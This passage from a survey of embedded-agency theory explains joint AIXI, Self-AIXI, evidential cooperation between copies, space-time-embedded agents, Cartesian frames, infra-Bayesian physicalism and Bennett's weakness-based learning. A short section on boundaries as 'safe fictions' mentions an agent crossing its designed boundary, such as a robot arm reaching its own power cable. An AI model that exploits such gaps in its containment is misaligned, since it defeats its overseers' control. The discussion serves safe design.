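For example, suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. In a generous world, the agent presses L 90% of the time, and every press brings a reward of 1. In a mean world, the agent presses L 10% of the time, and no press brings a reward. The choice of button doesn't affect the reward in either world, so AIXI expects 0.5 from each button. Joint AIXI takes the press as evidence about which world it is in, so it expects 0.9 from L and 0.1 from R, and presses L.

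This means joint AIXI uses a kind of evidential decision theory. Its choice is reasonable if the generous world and the habit of pressing L have a common cause, such as the same designer. If the link is only an arbitrary feature of the prior, the agent is choosing L because it suggests a generous world, when the world is probably not generous.

Joint AIXI's actions, like AIXI's, come from a process outside its own hypotheses, and Wyeth and Hutter could not find useful guarantees about how well it would predict them. They therefore studied whether joint AIXI's distribution would still learn to predict the percepts in the worst case, where an adversary picks the actions.

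In their test environment, each action is 0 or 1, and the reward is always the same digit as the action. A person would notice this within a few rounds. They adapted a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's distribution never learns this rule. They measure a predictor by multiplying together the probabilities it gives to the correct reward in each cycle. For AIXI's mixture, this product always stays above some positive number, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses and has a fixed initial weight. For joint AIXI, the product can fall to zero, in which case infinitely many of its predictions fall short of certainty by at least some fixed amount.

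The failure depends on the probability lost when some programs stop producing output. Suppose the distribution gives the correct reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0. The remaining 0.4 belongs to hypotheses in which no further percept arrives. Normalisation divides each probability by their total, 0.6, which raises the probability of the correct reward to 1.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalised distribution learns every deterministic computable environment, whoever chooses the actions. As long as the percepts keep coming, the probability it gives to the correct percept approaches 1. Together, their two theorems imply that in the copying environment, joint AIXI without normalisation keeps giving too much probability to the percepts ending, but does not come to expect the wrong reward. Martin and colleagues would interpret the end of the percepts as the agent's death.

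The positive theorem may not extend to environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think this unlikely, but the question is open. An agent that learns to predict the results of its actions may still choose badly. For example, AIXI with a dogmatic prior predicts accurately but never tries anything better.

Wyeth and Hutter point out a more important limitation of the negative theorem. No computer program can generate the adversary's sequence, and a working joint AIXI would choose its own actions, so it might never produce a sequence that prevents it from learning. Nobody knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments, so the common belief that AIXI fails once it has to predict its own actions remains unproved.

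Wyeth and Hutter also describe a hybrid that turns each hypothesis about the whole sequence into an environment that takes actions as given, and then updates its weight using percepts alone. The hybrid mixture predicts percepts at least as well as AIXI's mixture, up to a constant factor, so it would learn the copying environment. They conclude that the technical difficulties of joint AIXI justify Hutter's original decision to treat actions as given. On this view, the dualist model is partly a mathematical convenience, because the agent doesn't have to predict choices that its own hypotheses cannot reproduce.

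### An agent that is unsure of its own policy

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that has one set of hypotheses about its environment and a separate set about its own policy, which it uses to predict its behaviour. AIXI plans to the end of its life and assumes that it will choose the best action at every stage, whereas Self-AIXI compares only its possible next actions and assumes that it will then behave as the hypotheses about its policy predict.

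A chess player does something similar when she compares two moves by how she would probably play after each. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI arguably describes human planning, because people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

Looking one step ahead can develop into long-term planning. At first, the agent makes a choice that is one step better than its predicted behaviour. Its self-model learns to predict this improvement, so the agent next compares its options on the assumption that it will act better later on, and it improves on that behaviour in turn. Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's if certain assumptions hold.

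One assumption is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues did not show how to satisfy this, but Wyeth and colleagues later did, using reflective oracles. Another is, roughly, that an unusual action does not put the agent in a position where its predicted habits would lose it much more reward than usual. Meulemans and colleagues report that this second assumption fails for Solomonoff's universal prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a version of Self-AIXI that needs no such assumptions because it sometimes acts at random. Demski and Garrabrant also consider acting at random as a remedy for the five-and-ten problem.

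An agent can have a detailed model of itself and still be a dualist. Self-AIXI, for example, would not treat its own choice as evidence about what a copy of it will choose. Its beliefs about its policy and its beliefs about its environment start out independent, so an action changes only what it believes about itself. Wyeth and Hutter show that if joint AIXI's distribution had this independence built in, joint AIXI would predict percepts using essentially the same mixture as AIXI.

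### Priors over whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues drop the assumption of independence. Each of their agents has a prior over "universes", which are rules that generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs after each action and each percept, and chooses by evidential decision theory, as joint AIXI does.

Unlike joint AIXI, these agents include themselves among their hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this with reflective oracles, or with an oracle they designed that answers questions about the agent's predictions. If the prior gives the true universe some weight, the agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth, so the agent does not face Wyeth and Hutter's adversary.

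Unlike a reflective oracle, the new oracle leaves out the missing probability of programs that never finish. But all agents that use it must share a prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

This way of choosing is clearest when every universe is deterministic. Each possible action is compatible with some universes and rules out the rest, and the agent picks the action that leaves the most rewarding ones. Meulemans and colleagues remark that the agent acts as if its actions decided which universe it lived in, even though the true universe was fixed from the start.

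Meulemans and colleagues concede that a dualist agent could behave identically to theirs. Once their agent has worked out how likely each percept is after each action, someone could write those probabilities down as a single environment and give it to a dualist agent. But the dualist agent would be certain of its environment, while theirs would still be uncertain between many universes, which matters if it uses that uncertainty to decide what to explore.

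There is a more natural way to attempt the conversion, which is to split every universe into a policy and an environment and give the dualist agent only the environments. Meulemans and colleagues show that the result is generally not equivalent. They also prove that the difference vanishes under one condition. Let $w(\pi,\nu)$ be the prior probability of the universe that combines policy $\pi$ with environment $\nu$. If $w(\pi,\nu) = w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$ for every pair, the agent behaves exactly like a dualist one. They measure departures from this condition by

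$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

which they call the degree of functional similarity.

For example, suppose each player either always cooperates or always defects, with equal probability, and the agent's opponent has a 50% chance of being its copy. The probability that both cooperate is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.375$. If the two players were independent, it would be 0.25. The ratio is 1.5, so $S$ is about 0.58 bits.

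Such connections are common outside thought experiments. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, relatives share genes, and unrelated agents may find the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues also argue from Ockham's razor that a program for a universe with two identical agents has to describe the agent only once, so it can be about half as long as a program that describes two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that Solomonoff's prior always links policies with environments to some degree.

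### When similar agents cooperate

An agent can have good reason to cooperate even if it is not sure that its opponent is a copy. Let $c$ be the probability that the opponent is a copy, and suppose that an opponent who is not a copy cooperates with probability $p$, whatever the agent does. With the rewards in the table, the expected reward is $2c + 2(1-c)p$ for cooperating and $c + (1-c)(1+2p)$ for defecting. The difference is $2c - 1$, so an evidential agent cooperates if $c$ is above 1/2, whatever the value of $p$.

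Meulemans and colleagues apply this to two identical agents that play many rounds, care only about the current one, and do not know at first that they are identical. Suppose each starts with $c = 0.2$ and both defect. A copy was certain to make the same choice, but an independent player would have done so only by chance, so $c$ rises. If the probability that an independent player would have defected in every round so far is 0.2, then $c$ is now $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2)$, or about 0.56. From then on, both agents cooperate.

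The outcome depends on the prior. If the agents assigned a probability of 0.3 to an independent player defecting forever, $c$ could never rise above $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3)$, or about 0.45, and both agents would always defect. Ockham's razor favours a high initial value of $c$, but how high depends on the choice of UTM.

Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, in repeated games, their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them. Mutual cooperation between copies can be such an equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

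But putting the agent inside its hypotheses does not guarantee cooperation. A causal decision theorist could use the same universes, update its beliefs only on percepts, and still defect. Meulemans and colleagues say that they chose the evidential theory partly because it offers new ways to reach cooperation, and partly because current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities. Their result therefore shows what evidential agents will do, but is not independent evidence that cooperating is rational. They set aside theories that evaluate whole policies because these are hard to formalise in their setting, and this leaves Alice's problem with the card unsolved.

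A dualist agent can also learn to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that gives some initial probability to an environment that copies its action. It starts to cooperate under essentially the same condition as their own agent, but it does so because it falsely believes that its choice causes the other player's.

They argue that a high probability for a copying environment would be ad hoc, whereas Ockham's razor justifies taking identical agents seriously. This is doubtful, because an environment that repeats the agent's action has a very short program, so a universal prior would give it considerable weight too. Wyeth and Hutter chose it as their test case because it is the simplest one possible. The better argument for the embedded agent is that its beliefs are true, which would matter if the situation changed. For example, if someone replaced the copy with a different player,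 an agent that understood why the two had matched would know to stop relying on the match.

### Expectations that experience never corrects

This theory also faces the problem of actions the agent knows it will not take. To avoid dividing by zero, Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give every possible history a nonzero probability. But as two copies keep cooperating, each becomes almost certain it will cooperate, and in the limit the probability of defecting is zero. The theory then needs another way to determine what would have happened if the agent had defected.

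Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap by considering slightly less certain beliefs. Suppose the agent assigns probability $1-\varepsilon$ to both players cooperating and $\varepsilon$ to both defecting. However small $\varepsilon$ is, the agent still believes that if it defects, the copy will too. It expects a payoff of 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so it cooperates.

If the remaining $\varepsilon$ were instead assigned to the case in which the agent defects and the copy cooperates, the agent would expect 3 from defecting, and cooperation would collapse. Agents that always cooperate never observe anything that could decide between these two assignments. Meulemans and colleagues define an equilibrium in which all players agree on such expectations, but they take the missing expectations from a given probability distribution. In effect, they assume an answer to the question that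 Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory to answer.

The gap is wider when agents can also be wrong about their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. For example, an agent may always take the 5 dollars because it believes that taking the 10 would bring nothing. This satisfies their definition, because the agent acts on its beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them. The theorem also holds for dualist agents, which get stuck in this way when they have the dogmatic prior.

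Meulemans and colleagues conclude that such agents need to explore more than Bayesian reasoning alone would lead them to, and leave adapting methods such as Thompson sampling to future work. Exploration would soon teach the agent to take the 10 dollars. Exploration would be less reliable against a copy, because an agent that defects at random while its copy cooperates gets 3, a reward it could never get from a policy of defecting.

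## Agents computed by their environment, and where to draw the boundary

Meulemans and colleagues gave their agents hypotheses about whole universes, but an oracle outside those universes still performs the agents' computation. Orseau and Ring had already gone further in 2012, defining intelligence for an agent computed entirely by the world it lives in. They built up to this definition in stages, starting with an agent that is outside its world but has limited time to compute.

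### Limited time and memory

AIXI can compute for as long as it needs before it acts. In 1995, before Hutter defined AIXI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed judging a program together with the machine that runs it. The machine runs the program for a fixed time in each cycle, such as a hundredth of a second, and performs a default action if the program has not chosen one by then. The best program for that machine is the one that scores highest on average across a range of environments. This already answers part of Bennett's complaint, because the definition specifies the interpreter.

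Orseau and Ring combined Russell's idea with Legg-Hutter intelligence. Their program gets $\tilde t$ steps of computation per cycle and $\tilde l$ bits of memory, which must hold both its code and its working data. In each cycle it receives the latest observation, then outputs an action and the program that will run in the next cycle. It receives no record of the past, so it has to write any information worth keeping into that next program.

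No computer can work out which program is best by this definition. But the best program is an ordinary program that runs within the limits, whereas AIXI can never run.

### Code inside the world

Orseau and Ring next moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, and called the result a "space-embedded" agent. The environment can alter both, whereas in their other papers it could alter only one or the other. In each cycle the current program proposes a successor, and the environment determines which successor runs. Actions and percepts no longer need their own channel, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly. Only the computation still happens outside the environment, on an infinitely fast device.

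A space-embedded agent can in principle predict that its engineers will give it new sensors or more efficient code. According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI cannot, and neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. The designers of a Gödel machine could let outsiders submit new code with a proof, but this would cover only changes that the machine had checked and accepted, and engineers can also physically alter the machine without that step.

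Once the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any program, there is an environment that gives that program a reward of 0 in every cycle and gives every other program a reward of 1. Leike and Hutter's proof about Pareto optimality also relies on an environment that singles out one policy, but that environment can distinguish two policies only once they act differently. An environment that reads code can distinguish programs that behave identically. For example, it could give 0 to one program and 1 to a copy with an extra line that does nothing.

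This doesn't make all programs equally good. It means that any ranking depends on how probable such environments are, as it did for AIXI.

### The final equation

In the last stage the environment also runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring define the best agent of this kind, which they call "space-time-embedded", as follows:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

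Here $\pi_1$ is the initial program, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs at most $\tilde l$ bits long. At each later step $t$, $\pi_t$ is whatever the agent's part of the world then contains. The series of contents before step $t$ is $\pi_{<t}$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the same series with step $t$ included. The environment $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next content. The utility function $u$ gives the series so far a score between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, where the weights sum to 1. The value $V$ is a program's expected weighted score from now on, averaged over everything the world might do to it.

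Without the length limit $\tilde l$, the best initial program might be infinitely long, because nothing is yet known about the world and the program could prepare for everything. Orseau and Ring interpret the limit as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. It applies only to the initial program, which may grow later if the world allows it. There is no longer a time limit $\tilde t$, because the world now determines how much computation the agent gets, and an agent that built itself a faster processor would get more.

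This formula takes a single maximum, before the first step, whereas AIXI's takes one in every cycle. After that, the agent's behaviour is part of what $\rho$ predicts. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice, but note that the programmers are also part of the environment.

They also say that the equation avoids the problem of self-reference. It assigns a value to every candidate program and selects the one with the highest value, which may or may not reason about itself, depending on what works. But the equation treats each program as a free input to $\rho$, just as AIXI treats each action as a free input to its hypotheses. So the choice that Demski and Garrabrant found so hard to describe from inside the world still happens outside it, though only once.

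### Keeping a heart alive

Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. The initial program sets the colours of a square of cells, so a limit of 10,000 bits would allow a square of 100 by 100. The cells around the square can start in any state. The square contains a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's "heart", and the agent scores 1 for every step in which the heart survives and 0 otherwise. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart if they hit it.

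For example, suppose only two initial patterns fit within the limit. One leaves its heart exposed, and a glider has a 10% chance of destroying it at each step. The other builds a shield during the first step, when it has a 20% chance of losing its heart, and is safe from then on. If every step counts equally, the exposed pattern's expected utility over three steps is $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729$, or about 2.44, while the shielded one's is $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$. Over ten steps the values are about 5.9 and 8, so building the shield gives a higher expected utility only if the utility function covers enough steps.

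Neither pattern has to contain a description of the heart or the score. Orseau and Ring stress that $u$ and $\gamma$ help determine which initial program is best but need not appear in it.

They expect that an agent might have to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently to keep its heart alive. Whether it has to depends on the world. In the Game of Life, a square of four black cells never changes if nothing touches it. On an otherwise empty grid, a heart of this shape would get a perfect score by doing nothing, like the passive walker on its slope. A high score indicates intelligence only if $\rho$ contains dangers and opportunities that a simple pattern could not handle.

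Nobody knows how to specify such a $\rho$. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into" it. They give the example that our universe lets intelligent patterns persist for a long time, "partly thanks to our protective skulls". For the version with limited time and memory, they suggest a universal prior adjusted to include everything people know about the world. Using this prior brings back the arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine, along with Soares's problem of deciding which possible universes contain the agent.

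Wyeth and Hutter grant that Orseau and Ring's theory seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Their doubt seems justified, because AIXI's formula at least describes how an ideal agent learns from percepts and plans ahead, while Orseau and Ring's equation would apply equally to a bacterium, a boulder and a scientist without describing what any of them does well. Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow AI their framework might be a step backward from Russell's, because it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

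An alternative is to restore some of the structure, as Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) does by proposing agents that model themselves. Such agents can judge the value of more computing resources and avoid being predictable to other agents. Orseau and Ring's equation gives agents a higher value for these abilities if they help, but it does not describe the abilities.

### Which part of the world is the agent

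The equation also leaves unclear what $\pi_t$ refers to after the first step. The initial program occupies a definite square of cells, but the heart may drift out of that square, and cells that were never part of the program may come to protect it. Orseau and Ring say that $\pi_t$ is then best understood as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function examines. If the utility function counted black cells across the whole grid, the window would cover the whole world.

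They ask whether the agent's identity lies in its initial program, its utility function or something else, and what it would mean for such an agent to die. Suppose a collision destroys everything in the square except the heart, or leaves two hearts where there was one. The utility function still returns a score, but the equation doesn't determine whether the agent has survived, so in this theory the person who writes $u$ draws the agent's boundary.

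### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, accepted that people draw the boundary and tried to describe what happens when they draw it in different places. He set out the theory in 2020 in a series of posts that begins with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. A Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a rule that gives the possible world $a \cdot e$ that results when the agent takes option $a$ and the environment takes option $e$. It can be written as a table:

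| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

An agent can ensure a fact if one of its rows contains only worlds where the fact is true, and can prevent it if one of its rows contains no such worlds. It controls the fact if it can do both. The agent in this table controls whether it has an umbrella, but not whether it rains.

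Under this definition, the exact location of the agent's output matters less. A person typing a letter controls her finger movements, the key presses and the words on the screen, and the theory does not require choosing one of these as the real output.

Garrabrant defines observation in terms of choice as well. An agent observes whether it is raining if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches one of them when it rains and the other when it doesn't. The agent in the table cannot observe whether it is raining. If it could look out of the window first, the table would have two more rows, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny".

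It follows that an agent can never observe what it controls. If it could observe whether it was taking an umbrella, it would need the option "take an umbrella if and only if I am not taking one", which is impossible. So an agent in a frame, unlike the agent in the five-and-ten problem, cannot base its choice on already knowing that choice.

The same four worlds fit other frames. A frame with all four in one row describes a bystander who has no choices, and the environment determines both the umbrella and the weather. A frame with all four in one column treats the walker and the weather as a single agent that decides everything. By Garrabrant's definition, the bystander observes everything, because any conditional plan made from a single option is just that option, while the agent that decides everything observes nothing. He admits this sounds odd, but "observe" here only means being able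 to make a choice depend on something.

A frame can also include worlds in which the agent never exists. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does affects that world, so it no longer controls whether it has an umbrella, but it can still ensure that it has one if there is no meteor. AIXI has no comparable way to describe a world without itself.

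*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) shows how to move from one frame to another. Suppose a vault opens only if two guards both turn their keys. Together they control whether it opens. To describe one guard alone, we would move the other guard's choice into the environment, which the paper calls externalising. One guard alone can still keep the vault shut but can no longer ensure that it opens. Neither description is more correct, and each suits a different question.

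The boundary can also move when an agent makes a promise. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver choosing among three roads. The seaside road is worth 1, 5 or 7 to her depending on the weather, while the highway is always worth 5 and the country road always 6. If she commits to avoiding the country road, she becomes a smaller agent with two options, and the most she can guarantee falls from 6 to 5.

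Cartesian frames are still dualist. Within each frame the agent is formally separate from its environment and chooses freely, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat this freedom as their most basic building block. The theory therefore doesn't explain how a physical process comes to have options. It also allows silly frames, such as one in which a tossed coin "chooses" heads or tails, and gives no way to tell them from good ones. Its advance is that it lets us compare several boundaries and calculate what changes between them, whereas AIXI's designer fixes one boundary for good.

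### Asking which programs the universe runs

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposes defining an agent without a physical boundary. She and Alex Appel identify the agent with a program and ask whether the universe runs that program, and on what inputs. They call the theory infra-Bayesian physicalism.

The "infra-Bayesian" part is a way to reason without realizability, as Kosoy explains in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and it evaluates each plan by the member of the set that is worst for that plan. If it knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, it values a bet that pays 1 for heads at 0.4, and it also values a bet that pays 1 for tails at 0.4.

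Kosoy and Appel object that AIXI's kind of hypothesis gives the observer a special place in the universe. The event "every pixel of my camera is black" takes very few bits to describe from the agent's point of view. A hypothesis that the world works normally until every pixel goes black, and then does something extraordinary, is therefore only slightly longer than the hypothesis that the world always works normally, so AIXI would give it a fair amount of weight. But throwing a towel over a camera is no reason to doubt the laws of physics, and the event takes many more bits to describe in physical terms.

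In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is a joint belief about what programs output and the state of the physical world. The agent has to be uncertain about the outputs, even though they are mathematically determined, so that it can consider how the world would look if a program gave a different output. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform is then used to determine which programs the universe must be running.

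In the simplest case there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp would be on with probability 0.9 if the program output 1, and 0.2 if it output 0. The difference is 0.7, so under the bridge transform the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.7. If the lamp were equally likely to be on in either case, this minimum would be 0.

The test resembles the usual reply to Putnam's rock. The atoms in a rock would move the same way whatever the answer to a multiplication problem, so nothing about the rock indicates that it is multiplying. But the bridge transform gives only a minimum. It cannot rule out that a program is running, because a closer look at the world might always reveal it.

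To find itself, the agent applies the same method to its own source code. The agent exists wherever the universe runs that code, so there may be several copies of it, and none needs a physical boundary. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the underlying view as saying that a thing exists if a particular computation runs "anywhere in the universe in any way". The theory drops the separation between agent and environment but relies heavily on the separation between software and hardware. A critic who shares Bennett's concern about software would therefore find it more dualist than AIXI, while one who shares Demski and Garrabrant's concern about separating the agent from its environment would find it less dualist.

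### The monotonicity principle

The original theory also restricts what an agent can want. Suppose an agent thinks it is very bad if the universe runs a program that simulates someone in pain. The bridge transform never rules out that the universe is already running this program in some undetected detail. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it behaves as if the program runs no matter what the agent does, and sees no benefit in switching off a copy it can observe.

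Such an agent must therefore act as if more computation were always at least as good as less, which is called the monotonicity principle. If the agent cares only about its own experiences, death has to be the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. If it has wider concerns, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything it cares about.

Most people disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds that would be worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge the conflict and consider several responses. People may not be perfect physicalists, or the mathematics may need changing. People who say that some fates are worse than death may also give some probability to an afterlife. Another option is to accept the principle. Critics regard the principle as a serious flaw in the theory. The objection is strong, because the theory cannot describe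 a rational agent who wants to prevent suffering, which is a very common goal.

The principle may not be essential to the approach. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls it the biggest limitation of the earlier version and offers new definitions that remove it. An earlier sketch of such a change lets hypotheses specify directly which programs the universe runs, as long as they are consistent. For example, if one program's output determines whether another program runs, the universe has to run both or only the first.

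### Markov blankets

Another proposal is to use statistics to locate the boundary. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the Markov blanket of a variable as a set of other variables that screens it off from the rest of a model. Take a model in which fire causes smoke, smoke sets off an alarm, and the alarm makes people leave. Once the amount of smoke is known, learning whether there is a fire adds no information about the alarm. The alarm's blanket consists of the smoke and the people leaving.

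The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses such blankets to define the boundary of an organism. He divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the surroundings influence the organism, and active states, through which the organism influences its surroundings. The organism and its surroundings affect each other only through these states. AIXI's two shared tapes have the same structure, with percepts as the sensory states and actions as the active ones.

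Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected in 2022 that Friston treats a feature of a statistical model as a feature of the world. The blanket depends on which variables the modeller includes. If she leaves out the smoke, the fire becomes part of the alarm's blanket, and if she adds the battery, the battery does too, although the alarm itself has not changed.

A defender can answer that some models are more accurate than others. If every sufficiently detailed model shows that outside events affect the inside of a cell only through its membrane, the blanket reflects a real fact about what influences what. But few natural boundaries block outside influence so completely. Seth gives the example of nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes and so would cross a neuron's blanket almost anywhere. Blankets are also too common to identify agents. A neuron, a brain, a person and a stone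 could each have one, so we need a further reason to call one of them the agent.

### When the boundary is a safe fiction

Defenders of the dualist model can grant that the boundary exists only in descriptions of the world. Surveyors measure mountains even though a mountain's edge also exists only in descriptions. We have to decide which part of the world counts as the system before we can ask what it is trying to achieve or how well it is doing. On this view the boundary is a useful fiction, and building the most robust version of it is a good way to find out where it fails.

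Lewandowski and colleagues' theorem shows that the fiction of a separate agent is accurate over a given period if only the input cells influence the automaton's internal state during that period. A computer that plays chess in a locked room meets this condition closely enough for the length of a game, but probably not for fifty years, because parts will fail and someone will replace them.

Modelling an agent as separate from its environment can fail even when there is a perfect physical barrier between them. Two copies of a program in sealed boxes exchange no signals but still make matching choices, so a model that treats one copy as an independent part of the other's environment will be wrong. The model can also fail if the environment reads the program's code and responds before the program acts.

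An imperfect boundary also becomes less reliable when something searches hard for ways around it. The logic diagram of Thompson's circuit showed no connection between some cells and the output, but evolution selected a design in which those cells affected the output. A designer who relies on a boundary should therefore ask what the agent could gain by crossing it, as well as how much leaks through by accident. A chess program that can only move pieces on a screen may gain nothing. If the same program controls a robot arm that can reach its own power cable, the designer should move the cable or include it in the model.

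## A formal model without separate software and hardware

Kosoy and Appel removed the boundary between agent and environment but kept the separation of software from hardware. Bennett tries to remove both divisions in his theory. It contains no agents, and its "programs" are physical conditions that need no interpreter. He claims it allows objective statements about intelligence, whereas AIXI allows only subjective ones.

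### Enactivism and pancomputationalism

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that an organism's own activity determines what its surroundings mean to it, and rejected the view that a mind builds an inner picture of a ready-made world. In Thompson's example, bacteria swim towards sugar. Sugar is a molecule whether or not bacteria exist, but it is food only because something digests it. Bennett takes from enactivism the claim that mind, body and environment are inseparable, so a person who solves a mathematical problem on paper is thinking partly with the paper.

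He combines this with pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system computes. Some enactivists reject computation as a description of the mind because they associate it with manipulating symbols. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, reply with the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's distinction between abstract and concrete computation. An abstract computation means whatever people say it means, and a concrete one is what a physical system does. The paper uses "computation" only in the concrete sense, for any physical change from one state to another.

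This makes the two ideas compatible, but a falling stone also computes in this sense. Calling thought a computation therefore doesn't distinguish it from falling, and the rest of the theory has to explain the difference.

### States, facts and statements

Bennett starts with a set of states of the environment. He assumes only that states differ from one another, and nothing about what they contain. A fact, which he also calls a declarative program, is any set of states, and it is true in each state in that set. For example, "the lamp is on" is the set of all states in which the lamp is on. Such a program doesn't need an interpreter to run it for it to have its effect.

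A body can distinguish only some facts. Its vocabulary is the finite set of facts it can realise. A computer's vocabulary, for example, might consist of every fact about that one machine. The vocabulary defines what Bennett calls an abstraction layer, which he compares to a window onto the part of the environment where thinking takes place.

A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together. Suppose there are four states, numbered 1 to 4, and a body with three facts:

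$$a=\{1,2,3\},\qquad b=\{1,2,4\},\qquad c=\{1,3,4\}.$$

All three are true in state 1, so every selection from them is a statement. There are eight: the empty statement, $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$, $\{c\}$, $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$.

A completion of a statement is a statement that contains all its facts and possibly more. The extension of a statement $x$, written $E_x$, is the set of all its completions, including $x$ itself. The completions of $\{b\}$ are $\{b\}$, $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$, and those of $\{a,b\}$ are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$. The weakness of a statement is the number of its completions, so a weaker statement rules out less. In this example, $\{b\}$ has a weakness of 4 and $\{a,b\}$ a weakness of 2.

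### Tasks and policies

A task consists of a set of inputs $I$ and a set of correct outputs $O$. Each input is a statement, and each output is a completion of an input. In chess, for example, an input could be a position, and a correct output could be a continuation that ends in a win.

In most theories a policy is a rule that a machine follows. Here it is another statement, a condition that the body realises and that limits what else can be true of it. Bennett (2025), in *How to Build Conscious Machines*, his doctoral thesis, compares this to raising an arm, which changes what can happen next. A policy $\pi$ is correct if it allows all the correct outputs and no others:

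$$E_I \cap E_\pi = O.$$

Suppose the only input is $\{a\}$ and the correct outputs are $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,b,c\}$. The body has to make $b$ true whenever it receives $a$. Two policies do this, $\{b\}$ and $\{a,b\}$. They are indistinguishable on this task because both allow exactly the two correct outputs.

If the task gains the input $\{c\}$, with $\{b,c\}$ as a further correct output, the policy $\{b\}$ still works because it allows $\{b,c\}$. The policy $\{a,b\}$ fails because it also requires $a$. Bennett calls the original task a child of the larger one, and he describes learning as choosing a policy that fits the child in the hope that it will also fit the parent. He advises choosing the weakest policy that fits, on the principle that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". Because the vocabulary is finite, anyone with enough time can count completions, whereas AIXI's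 universal prior is uncomputable.

### Why the weakest policy may not be the shortest

In this example the weaker policy is also the shorter one, so applying Ockham's razor would lead to the same choice. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) gives a case where the two are supposed to differ, with $\{z\}$ as the shortest correct policy and $\{j,k\}$ as the weakest. But the case does not work as published, because $\{j\}$ is also correct, as short as $\{z\}$, and weaker than both.

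A different example makes the point. Imagine a house with five possible states:

| State | Facts that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | door locked, window shut, snow |
| 2 | door locked, burglary |
| 3 | window shut, burglary |
| 4 | door locked, window shut, sun, wind |
| 5 | door locked, window shut, sun |

The learner knows that "door locked, window shut, snow" is correct and that any statement including a burglary is incorrect. Two policies that fit are "snow", since there is never a burglary when it snows, and "door locked, window shut". The second policy needs both facts because burglars get in through any opening left unsecured. The policy "snow" has four completions, which add "door locked", "window shut", both or neither. The longer policy has five, because it can stand alone or be combined with snow, sun, wind, or sun and wind. Having more completions makes it weaker even though it is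 longer, and it still works when it is sunny.

Short explanations often succeed, even though length is a poor guide to how well an explanation generalises. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, attributes this to confounding, in which a third factor makes simplicity and successful generalisation occur together. If every possible fact were available, any condition could be written as a single fact, so no condition would be simpler than another. But real bodies have limited vocabularies, and natural selection favours those that can express many weak constraints in little space, so weak constraints tend to take short forms.

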